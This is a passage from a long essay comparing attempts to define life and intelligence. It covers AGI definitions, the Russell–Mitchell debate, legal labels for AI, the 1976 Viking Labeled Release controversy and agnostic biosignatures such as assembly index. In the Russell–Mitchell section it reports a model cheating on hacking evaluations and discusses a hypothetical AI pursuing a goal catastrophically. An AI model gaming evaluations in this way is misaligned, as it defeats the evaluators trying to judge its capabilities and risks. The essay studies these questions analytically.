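Morris and colleagues connect their levels with risk. They expect the most extreme dangers at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels of general AI, and think the risks of narrow systems come mostly from the people using them. They also warn that a model might become expert in chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning. A single overall level wouldn't reveal this combination, and they lean towards testing dangerous abilities directly.

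Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. They took the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on mental tests. There are ten areas, each worth 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
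- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- processing images
- processing sound
- speed at simple mental tasks

A score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

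The hacking system would score close to zero, because hacking isn't one of the ten areas, and the generalist would score close to 100%. The total can also hide large differences between models. A model with half marks in every area gets the same 50% as a model with full marks in five areas and none in the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend reporting all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers an alternative to the total that accounts for how consistent a model is across the areas.

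*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition also doesn't specify whether a model's performance counts if someone has to elicit it with a prompt. This matters to an assessor because a model that does nothing dangerous by itself may act dangerously when an expert gives it the right instructions.

Hendrycks and colleagues define dangerous kinds of AI separately from AGI. They define "Pandemic AI" as an AI that can design and produce new germs capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" as one that can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure such as energy grids. They write that either could arrive before or after AGI. The hacking system might well count as Cyberwarfare AI, which is what an assessor would need to know, even if its AGI score was close to zero.

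### Cleland and Chyba's argument, with "intelligence" in place of "life"

Cleland and Chyba wrote only about life, but their argument that it is too early for a definition can be adapted to intelligence. Intelligence may be a natural kind, as water is, in which case only a theory could reveal what intelligent things have in common. Nobody has such a theory, and it is hard to build one from a single example, the human mind.

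The argument applies best to people who want to capture what intelligence really is. Legg and Hutter come closest to attempting this, and they test rival definitions with counterexamples, as critics of definitions of life do. In 1921, one psychologist defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge and the possession of it. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent, which is much like asking whether a candle flame is alive. Chollet wants a definition that is useful for research, and Morris and colleagues want a common language for comparing models. Both can keep their working definitions while accepting that nobody knows what intelligence really is.

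The best evidence that intelligence is a natural kind is that people who do well on one type of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists attribute this to a general factor called *g*. If *g* were a real property of brains, as having 79 protons is a real property of gold atoms, it might be what all intelligent people share. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that, surprisingly, AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without using the research on *g*.

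*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reviews the objections to *g*. Psychologists find *g* with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden factors behind many correlated scores. The method can show that a common cause would explain the scores, but it can't rule out other explanations. The same correlations could appear if, for example, children who read well found it easier to learn mathematics. Critics also object that the reasoning is circular, because psychologists check intelligence tests against other intelligence tests.

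In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines. She points out that mental abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many abilities of AI models correlate strongly with the amount of computing power used to train them. This correlation needn't reflect a single underlying ability like *g*, because more computing power can improve many separate abilities. GPT-5's scores suggest that the abilities are separate, since it was excellent at mathematics but couldn't store new long-term memories. In a person this would be severe amnesia, but it was normal for language models in 2025.

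Intelligence may be a cluster of abilities that usually occur together in people but needn't do so in machines. If so, an assessor can't safely use a general label like "intelligent" to infer whether a system has an ability that hasn't been tested. It would be especially risky to conclude that a system isn't dangerous because it isn't generally intelligent.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues explain the lack of agreement differently. They say intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "health" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to call it good, so people with different values will draw the line in different places. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, which treats other work as less important. Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, although these seem no harder to measure than mental ones. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues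 think the public should have a say in such choices, and that AI companies wrongly treat them as technical questions. If intelligence is a thick concept, a better theory of the mind won't end the disagreement.

The cluster view and the value-laden view are compatible, because researchers can observe which abilities occur together and still have to make a value judgment about how many points each deserves. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that weights other than 10% could be reasonable. Calling something "dangerous" is also a value judgment, so assessors who test for particular harms face an easier version of the same problem. People who disagree about whether making coffee takes intelligence can usually agree that shutting down a hospital's computers is harmful.

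The claim that nobody has a theory of intelligence is mostly right. There is a mathematical theory of an ideal agent, AIXI, which would achieve the highest possible value of the intelligence measure Υ. But AIXI can't be computed, and the theory doesn't explain how a brain or a language model solves problems, whereas molecular theory explained the actual water that chemists studied.

Researchers may have more than one example of intelligence to study, whereas biologists have only one example of life. Hendrycks and colleagues call humans the only existing example of general intelligence, and Chollet argues that human tasks are the only ones on which researchers can meaningfully measure it at present. But octopuses solve problems with brains that evolved separately from ours, and engineers produce new AI systems every few months. Language models aren't an independent example because they learn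 from human writing. We may learn as little about intelligence in general from their resemblance to us as we learn about life in general from the DNA that all organisms on Earth share.

The argument is therefore a good reason not to treat any of the four definitions as final. Its practical advice, to wait for a theory, is harder to apply to AI. Astrobiologists can wait for a theory of life without much danger, but companies are releasing AI models now, so assessors have to judge them by other means, such as capability thresholds.

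### The Russell and Mitchell debate

On the Munk Debates podcast, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated whether the quest for "true AI" is a great existential risk. Russell said yes and Mitchell said no, and they spent much of the debate on what "intelligence" means.

Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people mean when they give it incomplete instructions. She said that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to complete a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be wrong to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell replied that a powerful AI could pursue harmful goals as easily as good ones, and that it is very hard to write down in advance a goal that captures everything people care about.

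Russell used "intelligence" to mean the power to achieve many different goals, while Mitchell included something closer to being helpful. Both uses are reasonable, but choosing between them doesn't settle the motion. If everyone agreed that the machine in Mitchell's example wasn't intelligent, the energy would still be gone. The debaters could have dropped the word and asked whether anyone might build such a powerful machine with so little understanding.

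Mitchell's definition is relevant to that question if it contains a prediction about how abilities develop. A machine has to understand a great deal about people, including what they want, to carry out a large plan in the real world. Perhaps no machine could become powerful enough to burn up the universe without also understanding that nobody had asked for this. If so, the disaster in the example is much less likely than it seems, and Mitchell and Russell disagree about more than the meaning of "intelligence".

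But a machine that understands what people want may still not do it, just as a con artist understands a victim's wishes without serving them. Evaluators call understanding an instruction a capability and acting on its intended meaning a propensity. In OpenAI's tests of cheating at hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol often tried to cheat and the more capable Astra never did. This fits Mitchell's expectation, but two models aren't enough to show whether greater ability or different training made the difference. Mitchell's argument also doesn't rule out misuse, since a model that understands instructions perfectly will understand a criminal's too.

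### When a label has consequences

Disagreements about the word matter more once a contract or law depends on it. Mitchell told Scientific American that different definitions of AGI could change how governments apply their policies. The computer scientist Pei Wang said in the same article that no regulation could fit all of these definitions.

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, excluded AGI from the OpenAI technology that Microsoft could use, so a great deal of money could depend on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2024 press report that the two companies had considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies announced revised terms that require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI.

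Profit is useful in a contract because accountants can measure it. But it is a poor guide to intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out, since the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. It is an even worse guide to danger, because a model that a company considered too dangerous to sell would earn nothing and so would never count as AGI. Morris and colleagues avoid this problem by defining AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

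The US government has changed its label for AI without changing the definition. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term as whatever existing law already counts as AI. That covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people, so an ordinary spam filter seems to qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, reserve "superintelligence" for an AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually every area of mental work.

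The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The day after the order, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey wrote in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions were unchanged for now, but that the new vocabulary would cause difficulties for organisations' AI governance programmes.

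Agencies have since used both terms, sometimes on the same web page. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would use the new term only for the most advanced language models, those at or near real superintelligence.

Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress in early December to ban superintelligence. The ban would cover spam filters if Congress used the executive order's definition, but it would leave the hacking system legal if Congress used the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues.

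## The Viking experiments: a test for life that was passed and then disbelieved

People who can't agree on a definition may still agree on a test, but they may not accept its result. In the summer of 1976, the Labeled Release experiment on NASA's Viking 1 lander gave the result its designers had decided in advance to count as a sign of life. Most of the mission's scientists came to think a nonbiological chemical reaction was the more likely cause. Half a century later, a few scientists still think the majority was wrong.

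### Three tests for metabolism

Each lander carried three biology experiments in a 15.5-kilogram box. NASA sent several because no single experiment seemed adequate for a first landing, according to *The Biology Instrument for the Viking Mars Mission* (Brown, Adelson and colleagues, 1978). All three tested for metabolism, but they gave any organisms in the soil very different substances to metabolize.

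Pyrolytic Release, the experiment with the lamp and the radioactive gas, normally added no water or food. Its designers assumed that any Martian organisms would live in Martian conditions and make organic matter from the carbon dioxide or carbon monoxide around them.

In the Labeled Release experiment, the lander sealed half a cubic centimetre of soil in a chamber and added about a tenth of a cubic centimetre of dilute nutrient solution. The nutrients were simple organic compounds, such as formate, lactate and the amino acids glycine and alanine, all made with radioactive carbon. If microbes consumed them and gave off a gas such as carbon dioxide, detectors would register the radioactivity. NASA's *Archive of Viking Lander 1 and 2 Labeled Release Biology Experiment Data* lists the assumptions that Martian life would be based on carbon, would consume at least one of the nutrients, and would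 give off a gas containing carbon. The designers also chose compounds they thought unlikely to react with Martian soil unless it contained life.

The Gas Exchange experiment was the most Earth-like. It exposed the soil to water vapour for six sols (Martian days, each about 40 minutes longer than ours) and then partly submerged it in a rich broth of salts and organic compounds. An instrument periodically measured the gases above the soil to see whether anything was producing or absorbing them. The experiment's inventor, Vance Oyama, expected Martian soil to hold large numbers of microbes similar to the bacteria in soils on Earth, according to *On Mars*, NASA's history of the project, which ScienceViews reproduces online.

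### A chemical instrument that became a test for life

The fourth instrument, a gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer (GCMS), measured the soil's composition rather than its activity. The lander ground up some soil, heated it in steps to as much as 500 °C, holding each temperature for 30 seconds, and passed the vapour into the instrument. The chromatograph separated the compounds in the vapour, and the mass spectrometer identified each one from the masses of its fragments. A dead microbe or a crumb of meteorite could give a positive result for organic matter, but an organism without carbon could not.

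The GCMS became a test for life in practice, as Cleland and Chyba point out, although NASA did not intend it as one. It had a biochemical definition of life built into it, under which living things are made of a certain material, whereas the biology experiments were based on the idea that life is a process. Almost everything on Earth meets both definitions or neither, so the difference was easy to overlook until the instruments gave conflicting results.

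### How the Labeled Release result met its criterion

Patricia Straat, who ran the Labeled Release experiment with its inventor, Gilbert Levin, explained what counted as a positive response in the Scientific American interview *Looking for Life on Mars*. Fresh soil had to release radioactive gas, and a second portion of the same soil, which the lander had first heated enough to kill microbes, had to release none.

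Viking 1 injected the nutrient on its tenth sol, and the first nine hours of data, which came in that evening, showed that the soil was giving off radioactive gas. About three weeks later the lander ran the control on soil it had heated to 160 °C for three hours, and the response was essentially gone. Straat says that these two results together met the definition of a positive result set before the mission, and that other scientists immediately proposed explanations that didn't involve life.

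The control was slightly flawed because heat was not the only difference between the two portions of soil. According to NASA's Planetary Data System, the duplicate portion had sat in a hopper on the lander for about 20 sols before it was heated.

The team then devised further controls. Straat reasoned that very few chemicals break down at 50 °C, but an organism adapted to the Martian cold might well die. Viking 2 heated a sample to 51 °C for three hours. The response fell but did not disappear. The readings also looked erratic, so the team tried again with another sample at 46 °C.

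Some scientists suspected that ultraviolet light had made the surface soil reactive. To test this, controllers had Viking 2 push a rock aside soon after sunrise and collect the soil beneath it. That soil gave as strong a response as soil from open ground.

The most puzzling result came about by accident. The team wanted to test another fresh sample on Viking 1, but the weather was getting colder and they feared damaging the lander's arm. Instead, they used soil that the arm had collected on sol 91 and that had since been stored in the hopper, in the dark, at 10 to 26 °C. When the lander added nutrient on sol 232, after 141 sols in storage, the soil gave no response.

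Levin and Straat later treated this as important evidence for life, since microbes can die in storage. But chemicals can also decay in storage, and nobody had specified beforehand how stored soil should behave if it contained microbes or if it contained only such chemicals.

### What the other instruments found

The Gas Exchange experiment detected a burst of oxygen in its first measurement, 2.8 hours after humid air reached the soil and well before any broth did. *What Is Life—and How Do We Search for It in Other Worlds?* (McKay, 2004) considers a biological cause unlikely because the release was so fast and also occurred in soil that had been heated. A sample that the lander had kept at 145 °C for three and a half hours still released about half as much oxygen.

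In the Pyrolytic Release experiment, a small amount of radioactive gas became organic matter, a result its designers had called presumptive evidence of life. The yield varied widely, and was highest in the light but still measurable in the dark. Heating reduced the yield, but by less than Norman Horowitz, who led the experiment, would have expected if organisms were responsible. Experiments on Earth later produced a similar effect with iron oxides.

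The team's first report, *The Viking Biological Investigation* (1976), allowed both chemical and biological interpretations and drew no conclusion about life.

The GCMS then found no organic matter that its team was willing to attribute to Mars. It did find two simple compounds of carbon and chlorine: methyl chloride, at 15 parts per billion at the first landing site, and methylene chloride, at up to 40 parts per billion at the second. The team considered both to be contamination from Earth.

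### Why most of the team rejected life

Gerald Soffen, the project scientist, is often quoted as saying, "That's the ballgame. No organics. No life." He was confident the GCMS would have found organic compounds if the soil had any. ScienceViews reports that he could have accepted organic matter without signs of activity, but not the reverse. Harold Klein, the head of the biology team, was more cautious. He said the lack of organics didn't rule out organisms but made the idea much less attractive. In 1978 he wrote that without the other instruments, the Labeled Release data would "almost certainly have been interpreted as presumptive evidence of biology".

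The GCMS result was surprising even if Mars had never had life, because meteorites carry organic compounds and some should have built up there. Their apparent absence suggested that something in the soil was destroying them. One candidate was an oxidant, a chemical that can break down organic matter by taking electrons from it. An oxidant could also have turned the nutrients in the Labeled Release chamber into carbon dioxide.

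Oyama worked out a detailed chemical explanation. Sunlight would produce hydrogen peroxide in the Martian atmosphere, and this would react with minerals to form superoxides, compounds that give off oxygen when they get wet. That would explain the burst of oxygen in the Gas Exchange experiment. When the Labeled Release solution reached the soil, peroxide would form again and oxidise the nutrients. Oyama compared this to hydrogen peroxide bubbling on a cut. Klein illustrated how chemistry could mimic life by noting that a steak ends up much the same whether an animal digests it or someone drops it in acid.

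This was a good hypothesis because it explained two experiments at once, and the oxygen supported it independently of the Labeled Release data. But nobody had identified the oxidant, and the details of Oyama's account have not held up well. *The Viking Biology Experiments on Mars revisited* (McKay, Quinn and Stoker, 2025) notes that hydrogen peroxide doesn't match the heat measurements from the Labeled Release experiment, and that iron in the soil should destroy it quickly.

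The biologists never all agreed. Ben Clark, who worked on a geology experiment in the next office, told Science News that he sometimes heard loud arguments through the wall (*NASA seems to be backing away from hunting for life on Mars*).

### How the GCMS evidence weakened

Soffen's argument depended on the GCMS detecting the organic matter of any organisms in the soil, and it now seems that it couldn't. Cleland and Chyba cite later work showing that the instrument would have missed about a million bacterial cells per gram. Primordial Scoop's *Autotrophy on Mars (3)*, which favours the biological interpretation, estimates that the carbon captured in the Pyrolytic Release experiment would be enough for about a thousand Earth-like cells. That population would have been a thousand times too small for the GCMS to detect.

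In 2008 the Phoenix lander found that soil in the Martian arctic contains about 0.5% perchlorate, a salt of chlorine and oxygen used in rocket fuel. Perchlorate reacts very little in the cold, but when heated it breaks down and releases reactive forms of oxygen, which burn any organic matter nearby. Viking's GCMS had to heat the soil to detect organic compounds, so it may have destroyed most of them.

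In 2010 Rafael Navarro-González and colleagues added perchlorate to desert soil from Chile, heated it, and obtained chlorine compounds like those Viking had found. The Curiosity rover has since detected organic compounds in the mud of an ancient Martian lake, at many parts per million. *An organics-forward approach to searching for life on Mars* (2026) adds that a reanalysis of the original Viking data found traces of chlorobenzene, a larger molecule that probably formed when perchlorate reacted with Martian organic matter in the oven.

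In 1976 there was already reason to doubt that the methyl chloride and methylene chloride came from Earth. On the way to Mars, each lander had heated an empty oven to check for contamination, and neither compound appeared. *Martian Methyl Chloride. A lesson in uncertainty* (Bains, 2013) traces how scientists nevertheless became surer that the compounds came from Earth. In 1977 the GCMS team wrote that the methyl chloride "could conceivably be indigenous to Mars", though they doubted it. By 1979 other publications were calling it a known contaminant, present in the expected amounts.

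The team had suggested that leftover methanol reacted with hydrogen chloride in the oven. Bains calculated that if there was little methanol, the reaction would have taken at least a thousand seconds at 200 °C, even with an industrial catalyst, but the oven held each temperature for only 30 seconds. If there was enough methanol for the reaction to finish in time, a large surplus would have remained, and the GCMS detected none. Methanol also couldn't explain the methylene chloride.

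Bains thinks people accepted the explanation because they had no other. Chemists in 1976 knew the chlorine compounds mainly as industrial products, and nobody expected rocket fuel ingredients in Martian soil. Bains is also wary of accepting the newer explanation too early, as people did with the first, because the 2010 experiment produced the compounds only at higher temperatures than Viking had needed.

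The discovery of perchlorate greatly weakened the "no organics, no life" argument that had persuaded so many people. But it also strengthened the case against life by showing that Martian soil has unusual chlorine chemistry, which makes a chemical explanation of the Labeled Release result more believable than it was in 1976.

### A chemical account of nine observations

Perchlorate can't explain the Labeled Release result directly, because it is too stable at the temperatures in that experiment. McKay and colleagues propose that cosmic rays slowly convert some of it into other substances, including oxygen, which stays trapped in the soil, and hypochlorite, the active ingredient of household bleach. They list nine puzzling observations and give a chemical cause for each.

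| What Viking observed | Proposed chemical cause |
|---|---|
| The GCMS found no Martian organic matter | Hot perchlorate destroyed it in the oven |
| The GCMS found methyl chloride and methylene chloride | They formed when perchlorate reacted with organic matter |
| Damp soil released oxygen | Water freed oxygen trapped in the soil |
| About half the oxygen remained after 3.5 hours at 145 °C | Heating drove off only part of the trapped oxygen |
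| Fresh soil released radioactive carbon dioxide from the nutrients | Hypochlorite reacted with the nutrients |
| Soil heated to 160 °C did not | The heat destroyed the hypochlorite |
| Soil heated to about 50 °C gave a weaker response | The heat destroyed some of the hypochlorite |
| Soil stored for about 141 sols gave no response | The hypochlorite decayed in storage |
| Soil from under a rock also reacted | Cosmic rays, unlike ultraviolet light, pass through rock |

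Laboratory work supports much of this. When Quinn and colleagues (2013) added hypochlorite to mixtures of soil and organic compounds, the mixtures released carbon dioxide at a rate that followed the Martian curve. Hypochlorite reacts with the alanine in the nutrient solution to form an unstable compound, which breaks down and releases the gas. Other researchers measured how well hypochlorite survives heating, and their results fit the weaker response at 50 °C. These findings advance the chemical explanation, because Straat had said that nobody could find a chemical that behaved this way.

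Nobody has reproduced the storage result in the laboratory. McKay and colleagues think it reasonable to expect calcium hypochlorite to decay under those conditions, because its stability depends on temperature, humidity and the surrounding minerals. But they say the conditions in the hopper are poorly known. That makes the explanation hard to test, since almost any rate of decay could be made to fit.

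Even so, their account needs only one unusual ingredient, which another spacecraft has found on Mars. They conclude that Viking did not detect life in the surface soil, but they don't rule out life elsewhere on Mars and want future missions to search salt deposits and polar ground ice.

### The case that scientists misread the data

Levin argued until he died that he had found microbes. He and Straat set out the case in a 2016 paper, and he summarised it for general readers in Scientific American's *I'm Convinced We Found Evidence of Life on Mars in the 1970s*. He counted four positive results and five controls that supported them. He also wrote that several thousand runs with soils and microbes on Earth had never given a false positive or negative.

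The thousands of runs show that the experiment could distinguish living soil from sterile soil on Earth. But soils on Earth typically contain many orders of magnitude less perchlorate than the soil Phoenix tested, so the runs can't show how the experiment would respond to sterile soil full of perchlorate that cosmic rays had been altering for ages.

One of Levin's five controls was also doubtful. He presumably counted the three heated samples and two stored ones. According to NASA's archive, the nutrient system on Viking 2 had frozen before the second stored sample was tested and may not have delivered a full dose.

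Straat disagreed when Levin declared in the 1990s that they had found life, but she changed her mind some years later as evidence of water on Mars accumulated. She still considered it a problem that nobody had found simple organic compounds such as glycine there.

*Viking Mars, Now 50 Years Old, Still Needs a Scientific Analysis* (Benner, Schulze-Makuch and colleagues, 2026) argues that all three biology experiments gave positive results by the standards of their own designs, and that the GCMS error ended the debate before it had properly started. The paper doesn't claim to prove that Viking found life, but it offers a hypothesis that skeptics can challenge. Martian microbes might make organic matter from carbon dioxide, store the oxygen they produce because the air has so little, and use it when moisture arrives. This would account for the results of Pyrolytic Release, Gas Exchange and Labeled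 Release in turn. The paper calls these hypothetical organisms BARSOOM, after the Martians' name for Mars in Edgar Rice Burroughs's stories.

The hypothesis is ingenious, but it was designed to fit the results, so the fit is limited evidence for it. It also needs an explanation for why soil released so much oxygen after hours at 145 °C, which should have killed the microbes.

Their objection to the hypochlorite account is stronger. To imitate thousands of years of cosmic rays, the 2013 experiments used gamma rays many orders of magnitude more intense than the radiation on Mars. The intense radiation produced hypochlorite quickly and gave it little time to decay. On Mars, hypochlorite would have been decaying all along, as bleach does in a cupboard, so the soil might never have held enough to produce the Labeled Release signal.

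Both sides can cite the storage result. If hypochlorite caused the signal, it decayed in the stored soil within five months. But the hopper was far warmer than the ground, which was between 21 and 84 °C below zero when the arms collected their samples, and most reactions are much slower in the cold. Benner and colleagues propose measuring how fast hypochlorite breaks down inside perchlorate crystals, which would be more informative than further argument about the 1976 data.

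Benner and colleagues also point out that in Pyrolytic Release, about 1% of the radioactivity remained in the chamber after the lander had flushed out the radioactive gas at 120 °C. It came off as carbon monoxide or carbon dioxide when the lander baked the soil at more than 600 °C. Horowitz attributed this residue, which was about a hundred times what he counted as organic matter, to gas that had stuck to the soil and the chamber walls. Benner and colleagues suggest that some of it was organic matter that perchlorate had burned. They accept that the soil could instead have absorbed carbon dioxide as carbonates, and nobody can tell from the data how much came from each source.

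McKay and colleagues leave Pyrolytic Release out of their nine points, partly because they say its samples never got hot enough to break down perchlorate. That is hard to reconcile with the final baking, which was hotter than the GCMS oven, unless they mean only the earlier stages. Their account of the other experiments doesn't depend on this, but part of the Viking data still lacks a full explanation.

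### Sound revision or moving the goalposts?

The Labeled Release criterion implied a definition of life without stating one. To pass, the soil had to contain something that turned the nutrients into gas and that three hours at 160 °C would destroy. Microbes and bleach both fit this description. The heated control was meant to exclude chemical reactions, but it could exclude only reactions that still occurred after the soil was heated. The strength of a pass as evidence for life therefore depended on how many nonliving things in Martian soil might behave the same way, which nobody knew in 1976.

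The best argument that the scientists were right to set the criterion aside is that they had lost confidence in an assumption behind it. Its designers had assumed that the nutrients wouldn't react with lifeless Martian soil. Then the Gas Exchange experiment showed that the soil gave off oxygen when it merely got damp, even after severe heating. Soil like that might well react with the nutrients too. Similarly, a doctor should stop trusting a blood test on learning that the patient takes a drug that interferes with it.

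Wishful thinking doesn't explain the decision either. Horowitz had doubted from the start that there was life on Mars, but Soffen had hoped to find it, and he gave up a discovery that would have made the mission far more famous.

The opposing argument is that a criterion is worthless if people can override any positive result by imagining an unknown chemical. Horowitz admitted that nobody could ever prove that the Viking reactions were not biological, but nobody could prove that they were biological either, because it is impossible to rule out every chemical that might one day be found. Scientists fix a rule in advance because they know they will be tempted to reinterpret the result, and the Viking scientists reinterpreted theirs almost at once.

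They also scrutinized the Labeled Release signal much more closely than the methyl chloride, for which they accepted an explanation that, according to Bains, nobody had tested. After they dropped the old criterion, they did not agree on a new one that a later experiment could pass or fail.

People who argued that Viking had found life also adjusted their standards after seeing data. The 50 °C control was not part of the original plan, and they began to count the storage result as evidence for life only after it had come in. Controls added later are useful, but they carry less weight than a criterion fixed beforehand.

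On balance, the scientists were right to withdraw the conclusion that Viking had found life, but any who then confidently concluded that there was none were wrong. The oxygen was a good reason to doubt that the Labeled Release signal came from microbes, but it was not evidence that the soil was sterile. Klein thought the oxidant was a likely explanation, but said that to declare Mars lifeless "would not be a scientific conclusion". Many others did conclude that Mars was lifeless, mainly because of the GCMS result, which has turned out to be the least reliable of the four.

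AI developers may have to make a similar decision. Suppose a company announces that it will treat a model as dangerous if it completes a certain hacking task unaided, and a model then does so. Engineers might discover that the solution was in the training data. They would be right to set the result aside, but they would need a new task to find out whether the model was dangerous. The company would also have a commercial reason to dismiss the result without testing the model again, whereas Soffen had hoped for the opposite of what he concluded.

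Levin proposed sending an instrument that could show whether the soil was using the left-handed or the right-handed forms of alanine and lactate, which are mirror images of each other. The 1976 solution contained both forms, and the detectors couldn't show which one was being used. Living things on Earth treat the two forms differently, while ordinary chemical reactions do not, so bleach should fail the new test. The test would still assume that Martian organisms share this preference, but it would address the main alternative explanation. No spacecraft has carried such an instrument. According to McKay and colleagues, Viking is still the only mission to have searched for biological activity on another planet.

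## Measures that assume as little as possible, for life and for AI

Levin and Straat could have detected only Martian organisms that consumed the nutrients the lander supplied, and organisms with a different chemistry might not have consumed them. Some astrobiologists therefore look for agnostic biosignatures, which don't depend on any particular chemistry. AI researchers similarly want to measure a model's capabilities without relying on a theory of intelligence. Both groups have dropped many assumptions, but they still calibrate most of their measures on the example they know best, which is life on Earth for astrobiologists and people for AI researchers.

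### Looking past Earth's chemistry

In 1965, eleven years before Viking, the chemist James Lovelock proposed a test for life based on physics instead of biochemistry. An undisturbed mixture of gases reacts until it reaches chemical equilibrium and stops changing. Living things keep a planet's atmosphere out of equilibrium by continually releasing reactive gases. DeMarines (2026) explains in *Signs and Signatures of Intelligence* that the sign of life is this imbalance rather than any single gas. The usual example is the methane and oxygen that the Galileo spacecraft detected together in Earth's atmosphere. Something must be replenishing the gases to maintain such an imbalance, but astronomers still have to work out whether the source is organisms or rocks.

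Pamela Conrad and Kenneth Nealson made a broader case in 2001. Their article, "A Non-Earth-centric Approach to Life Detection", appeared in the first issue of the journal *Astrobiology*, according to Scientific American's *The Search for Extraterrestrial Life as We Don’t Know It*. In *Searching for Life, Mindful of Lyfe’s Possibilities*, Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2022) explain why such an approach is needed. Suppose a probe found, in the sulfuric acid clouds of Venus, a molecule that on Earth only organisms make. It would be poor evidence of life, because anything living there would almost certainly have a different biochemistry. Wong and colleagues compare taking the molecule as a sign of life to finding a backgammon piece and concluding that someone is playing chess.

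NASA has paid for a systematic attempt. In 2018 it gave a five-year, $7 million grant to the Laboratory for Agnostic Biosignatures, a team led by the planetary scientist Sarah Stewart Johnson. According to NASA's *“Agnostic Biosignatures,” And the Path to Life as We Don’t Know It* (2019), the team looks for three kinds of signal:

- molecules too complex to form easily without life
- elements concentrated in small compartments, as potassium might be inside cells
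- transfers of energy that differ from those in lifeless chemistry, for example when iron oxidises

In another of the team's projects, researchers wash a sample repeatedly with random snippets of DNA and see how many stick. They expect a cell to have more places for a snippet to attach than a speck of dust does. The DNA is only a probe, so the organism needn't contain any.

In 2026 Harrison Smith and Lana Sinapayen proposed looking for life across many planets at once. They assume that life can spread between planets and that it changes the planets it reaches. In their computer simulation, these two processes produced a statistical link between where planets were and what they looked like. By grouping planets that were both similar and close together, they could pick out those that life had probably altered. They chose to miss many planets with life to keep false positives low.

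Astronomers could use this method without knowing what the organisms were made of. But it would miss life that never left its home planet, which may include the only life we know of. Neighbouring planets might also resemble each other because their stars formed from the same cloud of gas. Smith and Sinapayen recognise that astronomers need to know how much lifeless planets vary, and have so far tested the idea only in simulations.

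### How the assembly index works

The best-developed agnostic measure is the assembly index, which the chemist Leroy Cronin, the physicist Sara Walker and their colleagues use to measure complexity. An object's assembly index is the smallest number of joins needed to build it from basic parts, if anything already built can be reused. Scientific American explains it with the word ABRACADABRA, whose basic parts are letters.

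| Join | Pieces joined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B | AB |
| 2 | AB + R | ABR |
| 3 | ABR + A | ABRA |
| 4 | ABRA + C | ABRAC |
| 5 | ABRAC + A | ABRACA |
| 6 | ABRACA + D | ABRACAD |
| 7 | ABRACAD + ABRA | ABRACADABRA |

The index is therefore 7. The last join adds four letters at once because ABRA is already available. Adding one letter at a time would take ten joins for this eleven-letter word. A long object can have a low index if it is very repetitive. For example, a string of eight As takes only three joins (A + A, AA + AA and AAAA + AAAA).

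For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, not counting those to hydrogen, and two bonds join by sharing an atom. *Metrology of Complexity and Implications for the Study of the Emergence* (2026) gives an index of 7 for asparagine and 12 for tryptophan, both amino acids, and 21 for ATP, which carries energy in cells. The index ignores whether a chemist could carry out each join, so real synthesis usually takes more steps.

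A single complex molecule might be a fluke, so the theory also counts copies. It combines the two numbers in a quantity called Assembly:

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) × (nᵢ − 1) ÷ N, summed over every kind of object in the sample

Here aᵢ is the assembly index of one kind of object, nᵢ is the number of copies of it, and N is the total number of objects. An object with only one copy adds nothing, because nᵢ − 1 is zero. The total rises in proportion to the extra copies but exponentially with the assembly index. With equal numbers of copies, a molecule with an index of 15 adds about 148 times as much as one with an index of 10.

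### The experiment behind the cut-off of 15

Marshall, Mathis and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry*, tested whether a high index could reveal life. They first simulated molecules growing through random joins. In their model, a particular molecule with an index between 15 and 20 would form by chance about once in 10²³ molecules, roughly the number in 18 grams of water. No known instrument could detect one molecule among so many.

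They then needed a way to measure the index of an unknown molecule. A tandem mass spectrometer picks out one kind of molecule, breaks it up and records the masses of the fragments as peaks. A molecule with many different parts should produce many different fragments. The team tested more than 100 known molecules and found a correlation of 0.89 between the number of peaks and the calculated index. This let them estimate a molecule's index without knowing its structure.

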